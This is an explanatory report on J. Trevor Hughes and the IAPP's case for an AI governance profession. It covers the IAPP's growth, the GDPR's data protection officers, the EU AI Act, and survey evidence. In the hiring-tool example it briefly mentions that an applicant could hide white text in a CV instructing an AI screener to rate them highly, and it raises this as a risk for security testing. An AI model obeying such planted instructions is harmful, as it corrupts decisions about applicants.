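# J. Trevor Hughes and the IAPP's case for an AI governance profession

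## Who is J. Trevor Hughes, and how did the IAPP come to speak for AI governance?

J. Trevor Hughes is the president and chief executive of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit membership body in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. The association trains and certifies people who manage how organizations handle personal data and, since 2023, people who manage how organizations use artificial intelligence. Hughes and his colleagues call this newer work AI governance, meaning what people inside a company or public body do to make sure that the AI it builds or uses is lawful, safe and trustworthy. Elsewhere, the phrase often means government regulation of AI.

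Hughes has argued since 2023 that AI governance should become a profession with its own training and credentials. He has also argued that privacy professionals are well placed to do much of the work. IAPP leaders tend to make the two claims together, but either could be true without the other.

### From 300 members to 90,000

Hughes is from Canada and trained as a lawyer. According to his official biography, IAPP's *J. Trevor Hughes*, he earlier ran two industry groups, the Network Advertising Initiative and the Email Sender and Provider Coalition, and has testified on privacy before the US Congress and the British Parliament. He had worked as a privacy attorney at a Massachusetts technology company when very few companies had one. He told Business NH Magazine in about 2022 that the IAPP had some 300 members, a volunteer board and no headquarters when he took over. Privacy work then mostly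 meant posting a privacy statement on a website. Hughes traced the start of the field proper to 1999, when IBM appointed Harriet Pearson its chief privacy officer.

By the time of that interview, the IAPP had 75,000 members and 240 employees. The HR Policy Association's *J. Trevor Hughes* lists 78,000 members as of January 2023, and Hughes put the number at 88,000 in March 2025.

He credits the growth to legislation. In 2025 he cited a January 2020 estimate by the research firm Gartner that comprehensive privacy laws covered 10% of the world's population, and an estimate by the IAPP's own researchers five years later that put the share at 82%. The figures come from different organizations, so they are probably not quite comparable, but coverage clearly rose. Each new law gave companies more obligations and a reason to hire someone to meet them.

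Janine McKelvey, general counsel for data, AI and security at the British telecoms company BT, described her job at a meeting in Parliament in March 2025, recorded in the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025). To comply with the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, BT built privacy impact assessments, structured reviews of what a project will do with people's data and what could go wrong. It also keeps records of processing, an inventory of the personal data it uses and why. McKelvey's team writes policies and controls, trains staff and follows the laws of some 180 countries by looking for the principles that most of them share. The team has more compliance and assurance people than lawyers.

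McKelvey then explained how BT was extending all this to AI. The impact assessment now includes questions about ethics and human rights, and the company is expanding its data inventory to cover where it builds or uses AI. BT is a very large company with an unusually broad legal department, so its example can't show what is typical, but it does show why people at the IAPP thought AI governance resembled their own work.

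### 2023: the AI Governance Center

The association was already discussing AI in 2019, when a panel at its summit for Australia and New Zealand considered using privacy impact assessments to catch AI risks, as Moens and Selby (2023) recalled in *GPS 2023*. Hughes later said that in about 2022 the AI sessions at IAPP conferences began to draw more people and the articles more clicks. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022.

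The IAPP held its main annual conference, the Global Privacy Summit, in Washington, DC, in April 2023. Italy's data protection agency had just banned ChatGPT, and Canada's privacy commissioner announced an investigation on the summit's first morning, according to MLex's *AI sets the global privacy agenda*. Feuer (2023) wrote in *IAPP or “AI”-PP?* that more than 5,000 people attended and that AI crowded out every other subject. Moens and Selby, who also attended, left thinking that AI was an opportunity for privacy professionals to apply skills they already had. These accounts quote guests, chiefly the US Federal Trade Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, and are better evidence of the mood at the summit than of what the IAPP's leaders thought.

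The leaders set out their position on 10 May 2023, when the IAPP (2023) launched its AI Governance Center to offer training, a certification, a newsletter and an annual conference. Its press release called the center "a call to action for the privacy profession". In an open letter the same day, the IAPP told members that its board of directors had unanimously approved the center and asked them to alert their teams to the need for broader skills.

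In his statement for the launch, Hughes argued that privacy professionals were well suited to govern AI because they were used to unclear risks, unfamiliar technologies and overlapping rules from many countries. Mikko Niva, who then chaired the board and was Vodafone's global privacy officer, said that AI was spreading with an urgency possibly never seen before, that society had to make sure it was safe, and that "privacy professionals can step up to do this."

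The advisory board, too, drew heavily on the privacy profession. Five of its 17 members ran privacy at companies (Microsoft, Google, IBM, eBay and the sports retailer Fanatics), and several more were privacy lawyers or consultants. The board also included three academics, a Singaporean regulator and the president of the Responsible AI Institute.

A week later, in an interview for Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance*, Hughes was more careful about the limits of privacy professionals' expertise. He said they had "massively transferable skills" but also a knowledge gap. They would have to learn about algorithmic bias, testing for discrimination, content moderation and intellectual property, he said, because these had not traditionally been part of their work.

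In the same interview he said that in over half of cases, AI governance was already falling to the privacy leader. That goes further than the survey the IAPP had published at the launch, in which more than half of the respondents *who were designing an approach to AI governance* were building it on top of their privacy program. A company can build on its privacy program and still put somebody else in charge of AI governance. Hughes also promised that the IAPP would "stay in our lane" while it professionalized AI governance as fast as it could, which suggests that he already took a broad view of the IAPP's remit.

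That October, Hughes opened an IAPP conference in San Diego with a story about car brakes, which survives only as a paraphrase by the association's Washington director, Zweifel-Keegan (2023), in *Notes from the IAPP Managing Director, Washington DC, 6 Oct. 2023*. In the story, brakes made it possible to build fast cars rather than making cars slower, and responsible design would do the same for AI. Hughes published an article that week calling for the professionalization of AI governance. Zweifel-Keegan described the aim as a new profession "alongside the privacy profession", which was slightly different from what the IAPP had told its members in May. *AI Ethics, Algorithms and Other Takeaways from the First-Ever IAPP AI Conference* (Marathe, 2023) reported that the first AI Governance Global conference, held in Boston in November, filled all 1,200 places.

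### 2024: digital governance and digital entropy

On the last day of the April 2024 summit, about 200 people sat a three-hour exam on AI technology and law. Those who passed became the first holders of the IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. The journalist Swift (2024), in *Critical insights from the IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024*, took the exam as a sign that people increasingly saw AI governance as a profession distinct from data privacy, though the two overlapped heavily. Swift also reported that the IAPP wanted to work out how the profession would organize itself and which core skills its members would need, rather than define AI or dictate how anyone should govern it.

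The only account of Hughes's own remarks at that summit is one line of paraphrase in a law firm's summary. Hinshaw's *4 Key Takeaways for Privacy Professionals* (2024) has him saying that the breadth of privacy professionals' work is constantly growing. The IAPP's news staff went further in their report on the keynotes, writing that privacy was no longer "the singular mission" and that attention was moving to "digital governance", the association's term for managing privacy, AI, cybersecurity and related digital risks together (IAPP, 2024).

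Most of the people quoted in that report are guests. Australia's new privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said that organizations could model good AI governance on what they had built for privacy. That is close to the IAPP's argument, but Kind was speaking as a regulator, not for the IAPP. Caroline Louveaux, Mastercard's privacy chief, is a more ambiguous case because she later chaired the IAPP's board. She told the audience that privacy professionals understand data and technology "better than anyone else", a claim engineers might dispute.

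The theme of the IAPP's leadership retreat later in 2024 was "digital entropy", meaning the disorder that new technology and new regulation cause inside organizations. The association wanted its members to solve this problem. Klein, the IAPP's managing director for Canada, wrote in *Notes from the IAPP Canada* that most of the chief privacy officers at the retreat now had another responsibility in their titles, usually ethics, compliance or AI governance.

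The IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2024* (2024) came out in September. It drew on interviews with senior leaders at technology-heavy organizations and a survey with more than 670 respondents. Hughes said at its release that there was "massive disorder and a lack of structure" in how companies and governments were responding to digital risks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that he told organizations to appoint leaders to deal with the disorder, but his advice did not say that those leaders had to come from privacy.

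### 2025: Hughes makes the case at length

The fullest record of Hughes's thinking is the published text of that March 2025 meeting in Parliament. The parliamentary group calls it a "creative transcript", so the exact wording may not be his, but the argument is clear.

Hughes began his account with Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers who were alarmed by small cameras that people could hide. In 1890 they wrote a law review article arguing that the law had to change when technology did, and much of privacy law descends from it. Hughes said that law needs people to carry it out, and that the IAPP helps meet that need. He said AI was making this work harder because it raises questions of privacy, competition, intellectual property, consumer safety and discrimination all at once, while most organizations handle each in a separate department. A privacy and AI leader in London had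 compared the situation, in a conversation with him, to an operating theatre where everyone wants the best for the patient but nobody speaks the same language.

Hughes then admitted that AI governance professionals "actually don't exist". He said someone with expertise in all of cybersecurity, data protection, discrimination, consumer protection and safety would be "a unicorn". Organizations would have to retrain people they already had, and the world would need tens of thousands of AI governance professionals, perhaps hundreds of thousands. The IAPP had taken 25 years to reach 88,000 members, which Hughes thought too few even for data protection, and AI was moving faster.

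He named cybersecurity and content moderation staff among those taking on the work, so he wasn't claiming it for privacy alone. But he said it was going largely to his own members, and that over 80% of respondents to a survey had seen AI issues added to their work. The figure matches one in the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), but the question there was broader, asking whether the privacy function had acquired additional responsibility. As in 2023, his spoken claim is stronger than the published one, though this time the difference may be due to a transcription error.

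Joe Jones, the IAPP's director of research, spoke at the same meeting about an "alphabet soup" of British digital laws and the need for regulators to work across them. Hughes said that after setting up the AI Governance Center, he, Jones and others had toured capitals from Ottawa to Singapore to spread the association's message to policymakers, regulators and companies. The IAPP calls itself policy neutral and does not lobby for particular laws, but it evidently puts some effort into persuading officials that AI governance needs trained people.

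The Global Privacy Summit of 23 and 24 April 2025 adds little to this. CIO Dive (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people came and that OpenAI's Sam Altman gave the closing keynote. *The 30 Year Plan* (Breitbarth and Royal, 2025) reports that three outside speakers, among them the law professor Lawrence Lessig, reflected on the association's 25 years at the opening session. Even the IAPP's own article on the changing job, *How longtime privacy professionals are tackling the evolution of digital governance*, quotes only guests, from companies such as Meta and Dun & Bradstreet. Hughes returned to entropy in May, when he chaired a privacy conference panel on turning it into governance (Le Goff, *Talk at CPDP.ai 2025 Conference*). He took it up again in January 2026 in *Digital Entropy*, where he and David Botero wrote that new technology breeds disorder and that lawmakers must respond to it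 before they have staff who understand it.

### 2026: a summit without "Privacy" in its name

In 2026 the Global Privacy Summit became the Global Summit, with the subtitle "Privacy | AI governance | Cybersecurity law". Newman and Swift (2026), in *Global data-protection, AI pros set to converge on DC for IAPP summit*, pointed out that this was the first time privacy had not been the only subject in the title. Two IAPP leaders conducted interviews on the main stage: Jones with Prince Harry, and Caitlin Fennessy, the association's chief knowledge officer, with Salman Rushdie.

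Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center, argued in *AI governance has officially been woven into the IAPP Global Summit* (2026) that AI governance no longer felt like an addition to a privacy conference. Practical sessions on vendor contracts and risk assessments had replaced introductory talks on the EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. Casovan also expected that AI governance professionals would soon work beside AI agents that do some of the reviewing, but admitted that the conference had raised more questions about this than it answered. Casovan has a stake in the center's success, but outside reporters also described a conference that gave privacy and AI equal weight.

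A member of the IAPP's board who blogs as incbetter (2026) gave a less flattering explanation in *IAPP GPS 2026 reflections*. Some privacy professionals were quite happy to leave AI governance to others, incbetter wrote, but the profession as a whole was moving toward it, and the IAPP with it, "not least because the status (and budgets) of privacy teams seem to be waning." This is one well-placed person's view. If it is right, privacy teams have a reason to want AI governance work whether or not they are the best people to do it.

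The IAPP is still working out who AI governance professionals are. In September 2026 it published a skills framework that sorts AI governance into executive functions and professional profiles. According to Casovan in *AI Governance Skills Framework*, one of the questions behind the framework was whether every organization needs an AI governance manager.

Hughes was still president and chief executive in May 2026 (IAPP, 2026). The association now counts more than 90,000 members in 155 countries and has awarded 100,000 certifications. In its launch announcement of May 2023, it said it helped to "define, promote and improve the privacy profession". It now uses the same three verbs for "the professions of privacy, artificial intelligence governance and digital responsibility". Its full name still mentions only privacy, but it used just the initials when it announced its new directors in February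 (IAPP, 2026).

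## Why do IAPP leaders say AI governance needs a profession?

The IAPP made its fullest case for a profession in an article of October 2023, *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*. Zweifel-Keegan described it that week as Hughes's "call to action", which is the best evidence that Hughes wrote it. The author writes for the association rather than in the first person, so the argument is probably the IAPP's official position as well as his. It runs roughly like this:

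1. Rules about AI do nothing unless people inside organizations apply them.
2. Organizations will soon need hundreds of thousands of people who can do this, and there are far too few.
3. Retraining people from existing fields will close only part of the gap.
4. Organizations that wait for AI laws before they build this workforce will repeat what happened under the GDPR, when companies were still catching up long after the law took effect. Fixing the problem later will also cost more.
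5. So training, credentials and the other parts of a profession should come now, ahead of the law.

Hughes listed privacy alongside cybersecurity, data governance, risk management, compliance and organizational ethics as a source of recruits, and gave it no special place among them. The article therefore supports the claim that AI governance needs a profession, but gives little evidence that privacy professionals are becoming that profession.

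Rules need people, but that alone doesn't show that AI governance needs a profession, because a company can train its own staff to review AI systems without any of them joining one. Near the end of the article, Hughes argued that a profession spreads the same practices across industries and borders, and adapts more nimbly than regulation and enforcement can alone. Until one exists, he wrote, results will vary widely. That seems plausible, but he offered no evidence for it, such as a comparison of companies that employ certified privacy staff with companies that don't.

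The evidence for a shortage is mixed. In a press release from the same week, the IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023), Hughes said that 60% of organizations had an AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year, while only 20% had a designated AI governance professional. He called the difference a workforce gap. Some of it is a matter of timing, because the 60% includes organizations that hadn't started and had no reason to have appointed anyone. The IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites a survey in which a minority of respondents named each of two staffing problems as a key challenge: 33% named a lack of training and certification, and 31% a complete lack of qualified people.

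The forecast of hundreds of thousands has even less support. Hughes gave no calculation for it, and when the IAPP put its AIGP training course on sale that autumn, he said the world needed "tens of thousands". At that point, 45 organizations had promised to train a little over 1,000 employees in total. The IAPP's training director, Marla Berry, said her team had built the course in 17 weeks, when such programs typically take a year.

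Hughes explained why the need was urgent in InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?* in May 2023. He said no country had a comprehensive AI law yet, AI was growing too fast to wait for one, and no organization was training people to govern AI inside companies. He expected such a law to come, and thought the EU might pass its AI Act that autumn.

### Four conditions for a profession

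The October article names four things that turn a kind of work into a profession. One is specialist knowledge, which associations, governments and international bodies keep up to date. Privacy professionals could draw on decades of agreement about common principles, and they share methods such as the impact assessment. AI governance has had much less time to develop common principles and methods. Berry expected to revise the AIGP course more often than the IAPP's other courses, which are updated yearly.

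A profession also needs credentials that employers recognize. The IAPP's privacy certificates include one in European law (CIPP/E) and one in running a privacy program (CIPM). Pfeifle and Heimes pointed out in *Study: GDPR's global reach to require at least 75,000 DPOs worldwide* (2016) that both are certified under ISO 17024, an international standard for schemes that certify people. They also cited Eric Lachaud, who had concluded in the journal *International Data Privacy Law* that the two together were the most suitable certification for a data protection officer.

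There is also regulatory recognition, meaning laws that require organizations to put a qualified person in charge. The example from privacy is the data protection officer (DPO). For AI, Hughes could offer only early signs. A US executive order directed federal agencies to name responsible officials and train them, a proposed Canadian code on generative AI called for something similar, and drafts of the EU AI Act required competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

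The last condition is a shared set of norms and ethics. Hughes cited the codes of conduct in law and medicine, but no example from privacy. The closest one is probably the Privacy Law Specialist title, for which the IAPP checks a lawyer's ethics as well as knowledge and skill. But lawyers already have a code of conduct, so the title isn't evidence that privacy professionals developed their own.

An association can write a syllabus, run exams and draft a code, but it can't make companies appoint anyone. The GDPR matters so much to the argument because it requires some companies to appoint data protection officers.

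### What the GDPR did for privacy

Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) set out who needs a data protection officer (DPO) and what the DPO does. Public authorities must have one, except courts acting in their judicial role. Any other organization must have one if its core business involves regular and systematic large-scale monitoring of people, or large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records.

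The DPO must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. The GDPR doesn't require a certificate, so a company can appoint someone who has never taken an IAPP exam. The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor, and companies in the same group can share one.

The DPO advises the organization on its duties, monitors whether it meets them (including how it trains and audits its staff), gives advice on impact assessments and deals with the regulator. The law requires the organization to provide resources and involve the DPO early in everything that concerns personal data. The organization can't tell the DPO how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalize the DPO for doing them. The DPO reports to the highest level of management and may do other work only if it creates no conflict of interest.

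The IAPP first estimated that Europe and the United States would need at least 28,000 DPOs to comply with the GDPR (*Study: At least 28,000 DPOs needed to meet GDPR requirements*, 2016). Later that year, Pfeifle and Heimes extended the estimate to the whole world and arrived at 75,000.

Their method was rough. They left out every company with fewer than 250 employees, then guessed which of the rest would need a DPO. They included all financial institutions, all large information and communication companies, up to half of large firms in fields such as transport and hotels, and anyone with at least 5,000 employees. After adding public bodies, they estimated that the EU would need roughly 24,000 DPOs. They estimated 9,000 for the United States and scaled that figure for other countries by their trade with Europe, which gave 7,568 for China.

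The actual number was much higher than forecast. Caitlin Fennessy, then a researcher at the IAPP, collected registrations from 12 European countries and extrapolated to the rest. In *Study: An estimated 500K organizations have registered DPOs across Europe*, Fennessy (2019) estimated that about half a million organizations had registered a DPO by the time the GDPR had been in force for a year.

These figures count different things, since many organizations share a DPO. In France, almost 52,000 organizations had registered fewer than 18,000 DPOs between them. If the same ratio held across Europe, half a million organizations would have had around 170,000 DPOs. Close to 200,000 of the organizations were in Germany, which had required DPOs before the GDPR, so a good part of this demand wasn't new. Even so, France alone had three quarters as many DPOs as the IAPP had predicted for the entire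 EU, so the IAPP was evidently wrong to leave out small companies.

So Hughes was right that a legal duty can create far more demand than anyone expects, but it is less clear whether it created a shortage. Half a million organizations registered a DPO within about a year. In a 2016 survey that Pfeifle and Heimes described, four in ten companies planned to make their existing privacy leader the DPO, and half planned to appoint or train another current employee. Fewer than one in ten expected to look outside. The respondents were people the IAPP already knew, so their companies were probably better prepared than most. Some of the DPOs may also have been poorly qualified, which a count of registrations doesn't measure.

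Around 2022 Hughes made a much bigger forecast, telling Business NH Magazine that the world would need 1.5 to 2.5 million privacy professionals within five to ten years. He also said that a national privacy law in the United States would be a "massive catalyst" for growth. The forecast falls due in about 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can call it wrong yet. But the October 2023 article put the shortage of privacy professionals in the tens of thousands. The two figures are consistent only if more than a million people were already doing privacy work, or if nearly all the growth was still to come.

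The one time the IAPP showed how it calculated an estimate, the number was far too low, so its record doesn't suggest that it always exaggerates. But nobody outside the IAPP can check its larger numbers, including its figure of hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals.

### Has the law followed for AI?

The EU did pass its AI Act in 2024, but the Act has no equivalent of the DPO. It comes closest in two places.

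Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally told organizations that provide or use AI to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, took a relaxed view of this requirement, which may have limited the market for training. Its *AI literacy* guidance says companies don't need standardized training, an outside certificate or an AI officer to comply. The law firm Travers Smith agreed in *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement* that companies don't need to appoint an officer or set up a governance board.

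The EU has since weakened the duty. A proposal of November 2025 would have replaced it with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament wanted to keep some obligation and partly succeeded. The final text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organizations to "take measures to support" the AI literacy of their staff, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators said that strict obligations didn't suit every organization and put an extra burden on smaller ones. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

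Article 26(2) is stricter. It requires organizations that use high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to assign competent people to oversee it. Agent Liability EU, a website on AI liability, argues that companies can't do this without first making their staff AI literate. The 2026 amendments kept the duty but postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

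Even when it applies, the duty may not create many jobs for AI governance professionals. A recruiter with the right training and enough authority to overrule the software could probably oversee it. Nobody has to take charge of AI across the whole organization, as a DPO does for personal data.

One amendment does help privacy staff by letting organizations reuse the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment when they must assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights. That gives these organizations a practical reason to involve the people who wrote the earlier assessment. This supports having privacy professionals do the work, but it isn't evidence either way on whether the work needs a new profession.

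In March 2024 the White House's budget office told US federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the Trump administration kept the role when it rewrote the guidance in April 2025. The role is closer to a DPO than anything in the EU AI Act, since it puts a named person in charge. But the guidance doesn't apply to private companies, where most of the IAPP's hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals would presumably work.

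### The light switch

By 2026 Hughes was openly discussing the possibility that the law wouldn't support the profession. On 20 February he chaired a panel at the India AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026).

Hughes pointed out that the first summit was called the AI Safety Summit, a later one the AI Action Summit, and this one the AI Impact Summit. The EU was diluting its AI Act before it had fully taken effect, and hardly anyone at the event was talking about new laws. "There clearly is a deregulatory mood in the air," he said. But about half the banners in the exhibition hall mentioned trust, safety or privacy.

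He also said that other countries hadn't copied the EU AI Act as they had the GDPR. By his count, more than 120 countries now have privacy laws, many of them derived from the GDPR, but he saw no such "Brussels effect" for AI.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, partly disagreed. She cited a Colorado law on high-risk AI, transparency laws in California and New York, and a Utah law that lets companies test AI under relaxed rules. Denise Wong, a Singaporean regulator, said her country bans AI deepfakes of election candidates but leaves most other uses to existing laws and guidance, and that its government hadn't yet seen a need for a general AI law.

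So lawmakers are borrowing parts of the EU's approach, and Hughes may have been too gloomy. But none of the examples Givens and Wong gave was a duty to appoint a qualified person, which is the part the IAPP's argument most depends on. Some of these laws may contain such a duty, but nobody on the panel mentioned one.

Hughes answered the deregulatory mood by arguing that "risk exists regardless of whether there's a law in place or not", so businesses have to respond either way. He illustrated this with a story about the installation of electric light in the White House in 1891. President Benjamin Harrison and his wife, Caroline, were so afraid of the switches that they hired an electrician, Ike Hoover, to flip them. Hughes took the story to show that people won't use a technology they don't trust.

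The story illustrates trust well, but it is slightly awkward for a new profession, because people soon learned to flip their own switches and Hoover went on to become the White House's chief usher. Electricity also created a permanent need for qualified electricians, who do the dangerous work that most people never see. AI governance could likewise need permanent specialists, or people could learn to handle it themselves.

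Even without an AI law, much of the risk a business runs with AI is legal. Givens said that companies buying AI expect to be the ones sued if it goes wrong. John Edwards, the UK's information commissioner, said that British data protection law already covers AI wherever it uses personal data, and he saw no gap in its coverage of the applications now available.

But existing law works only if somebody can tell that a company has broken it. Givens gave the example of hiring software that ignores applicants over a certain age. This is illegal in the United States, but a rejected applicant has almost no way to find out and would struggle to prove it in court. As Hughes said, the harm exists whether or not there is an AI law. But the risk to the business may be small, and companies pay for AI governance staff because of that risk.

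### Can the case survive without legal recognition?

Some evidence suggests that companies will do the work anyway. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) found that 77% of the organizations surveyed were working on AI governance, as were over 85% of those that used AI. The IAPP wrote the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and neither publisher is neutral. Some of these organizations were surely preparing for the EU's rules. Still, they had started without a law forcing them to appoint an AI officer.

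American privacy is a better precedent here than the GDPR. The United States has no general DPO requirement, but Fennessy found in 2019 that a typical American chief privacy officer earned $212,000, against $142,000 in the EU outside Britain. Lawsuits, state laws and enforcement evidently persuaded companies to value the job. That same year, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle privacy violations with the Federal Trade Commission. Hughes had made a similar point earlier in *Study: 75,000 data protection officers needed by 2019*, where he called good business "a major driver" of the profession alongside the law.

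This suggests that an AI governance profession could grow without a legal mandate, provided companies face real consequences when their AI does harm. It would probably grow more slowly than the IAPP hoped in 2023. There would also be less reason to hurry, since much of the urgency came from the fear that laws would take effect before there were enough people to do the work, and the EU has now postponed its main deadlines.

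The lack of legal protection might matter more than slower growth. A DPO who objects to a project has a legal right to resources, a reporting line to top management and protection from being fired for doing the job. An AI governance manager whose position rests only on company policy has whatever protection the company chooses to give, even after passing the AIGP exam.

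## Are privacy professionals becoming AI governance professionals?

The strong claim is that privacy staff are becoming AI governance staff, and that soon mostly the same people will do both jobs. IAPP leaders rarely go that far. Two researchers at the IAPP (2023) came close in the *IAPP-EY Privacy Governance Report 2023*, which the association wrote with the accounting firm EY, when they said it was becoming more essential for privacy governance to "even become the governance of everything".

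Hughes made a weaker claim in 2023, when he said that privacy professionals had transferable skills but also a knowledge gap. This could be true even if most AI governance staff came from other fields. Nurses have many skills that would transfer to social work, but few social workers used to be nurses.

### Buying a tool to screen job applicants

Suppose a company wants to buy AI software that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. Its privacy manager would probably start with a privacy impact assessment, and much of the usual form would work unchanged. The form covers what information the tool collects, why the company needs it, how long the company will keep it and whether the vendor may use it for anything else. The manager would also check that the company tells applicants about the tool and that a rejected applicant can ask a person to review the decision.

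Troester-Falk, in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, argues that privacy teams have done this kind of work for years under other names. She runs a privacy consultancy and has written a book for new chief privacy officers. Her examples include disparate impact assessments, which check whether a practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. Hughes seems to disagree, since he counted discrimination testing among the things privacy professionals hadn't traditionally done. Both could be right, because a privacy manager can know that the company needs such a test without knowing how to run one.

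AI also makes some familiar privacy questions harder to answer. Say an applicant asks the company to delete her CV. The privacy manager knows how to find the copies and which vendors hold them. But if a vendor trained its model on the CV, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The vendor might have to retrain the model or use "unlearning" techniques, which Troester-Falk says many vendors haven't implemented at scale. The privacy manager needs to know enough to ask the vendor about these methods, but not how to carry them out.

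The bias test is harder still. If the tool recommends 30% of applicants under 40 and 18% of older ones, the gap may suggest discrimination but doesn't prove it. A statistician has to work out whether the sample is large enough, whether the two groups had similar qualifications, and whether the tool is using something like graduation year as a stand-in for age. An employment lawyer may have to say how large a gap the law tolerates in each country where the company hires. The test also requires the applicants' ages, but privacy managers spend much of their time telling colleagues not to collect personal data they don't need.

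Troester-Falk would let the privacy team require the test but have data scientists choose the measures and run it. She would have security staff attack the system to find weaknesses. In this case, an applicant might hide white text on a CV telling the tool to rate them highly. The company may also need to buy monitoring software or pay an outside auditor, since the vendor could update the model after the purchase and make the original test out of date. Intellectual property and content moderation, which Hughes also told privacy professionals to learn, hardly come up here but would matter more for a chatbot or an image generator.

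So the privacy manager could reasonably run the review but couldn't finish it alone. Troester-Falk says many companies have nobody to do the rest. The machine learning team may be small and overloaded, and the company may have no AI security staff at all, so the privacy team ends up with work that isn't really its own. This makes the surveys harder to interpret, because a privacy team that reports being responsible for AI governance may have the job because it is the best team for it or because nobody else wanted it.

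*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), which the IAPP published with Credo AI, describes AI governance at Randstad, a staffing company that has dealt with hiring tools on a large scale. In 2018, Randstad's legal and data protection department noticed that machine learning could raise legal problems and brought in the IT department. Randstad has no separate AI governance function. It gave existing employees time for the work and later hired people with skills it lacked. The program gradually moved from IT toward privacy and compliance, partly because the chief technology officer left.

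### What the surveys measured

Hughes told Tech Brew in May 2023 that AI governance was already falling to the privacy leader in over half of cases. He was relying on a survey of IAPP members by the association and the consulting firm FTI. Among respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance, the survey found that 50% were building on a privacy program, which doesn't show who was in charge. The figure also excludes respondents who weren't designing an approach. If, for example, half of all respondents were designing one, the finding would cover only a quarter of the total. Later in the same interview, Hughes said that companies were using "the existing structures in place within the privacy department", which is much closer to what the survey found.

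The IAPP's 2023 survey with EY asked hundreds of professionals about strategic priorities for privacy. AI governance ranked second, chosen by 33% of respondents, up from ninth in 2022, when 20% chose it. Respondents in Asia (40%) and Europe (38%) chose it more often than those in North America (30%). These results show that privacy teams were paying attention to AI, but not that they were in charge of governing it. Most of these teams also had little room to expand, since 63% of respondents reported no current recruitment and 67% said their budget was too small. The IAPP and EY used the same survey for a separate report on professionalizing AI governance. The staffing complaints in that report are evidence of a shortage, but they don't show who was filling it.

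In spring 2024 the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, about two thirds of them at organizations headquartered in North America. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2024* and *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* probably all draw on this survey. If so, agreement among the three reports adds little evidence, and the 2025 report is based on answers from spring 2024.

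Fuelle and Sentinella give the most useful figures from the survey. Respondents answered one question about which function had primary responsibility for AI governance and another about which functions "have or will have additional responsibility", in the wording of the *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* (2025).

| Function | Primary responsibility | Additional responsibility, now or expected |
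|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% |
| IT | 17% | 52% |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% |
| Security | 5% | 53% |

The second column leaves out organizations where the function already leads, so adding the two columns gives a rough idea of how often each function has, or will have, any part in the work. Privacy comes to 79%, not far above legal and compliance at 77% and IT at 69%.

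These numbers count against the strong claim. Privacy teams led AI governance in fewer than a quarter of organizations, even though a privacy association ran the survey. If the respondents were mostly privacy people, the true share is probably lower. But some privacy teams are part of legal departments, as Randstad's is, so privacy staff may be in charge at some of the organizations in the legal row.

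Fuelle and Sentinella argue that privacy is nevertheless one of the better choices to lead AI governance. Where privacy led, 67% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their organization could comply with the EU AI Act, compared with 52% of all respondents and 36% where IT led. The figure was 74% where ethics and compliance led. But none of the Act's duties applied yet when the survey was taken in the spring of 2024, so nobody could have tested this confidence. Many respondents were presumably rating their own department. Organizations where IT led were also less likely to use AI, so they had less reason to prepare.

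The obstacles that respondents named offer a better argument for privacy professionals' role in AI governance. The two most common, at 49% each, were that people didn't understand AI technology and that they didn't understand their legal obligations. Privacy professionals are used to explaining legal obligations to reluctant colleagues, but they have no particular advantage in explaining the technology.

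The most recent figure comes from the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. According to Troester-Falk, the report found that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance responsibilities. That is well below the "over 80%" that Hughes mentioned in Parliament in March 2025. The 68% figure doesn't measure how much of a privacy professional's week AI takes up, and it isn't comparable with the 57% in the table, which counts organizations and includes expectations.

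### Asking the wrong people

Surveys of the IAPP's own circle clearly show that privacy professionals are getting AI work, but they are a poor measure of how much of the world's AI governance work privacy professionals do. If one privacy manager and nine engineers review AI systems at a company, a survey of privacy managers there would find that 100% of them do AI governance, even though they are only a tenth of the people doing it. Companies with no privacy staff probably wouldn't appear in the survey at all.

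Surveys of other professions have found similar results. Prickett (2026), in *AI governance becomes top future skill for entity compliance leaders*, reported for Compliance Week that a different group of compliance managers also ranked AI governance as the top future skill. Security and audit staff have a claim to the work too. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, reported that ISACA, an association for both, is adding a governance-focused AI credential. A survey of auditors might well find that they are also taking on AI governance.

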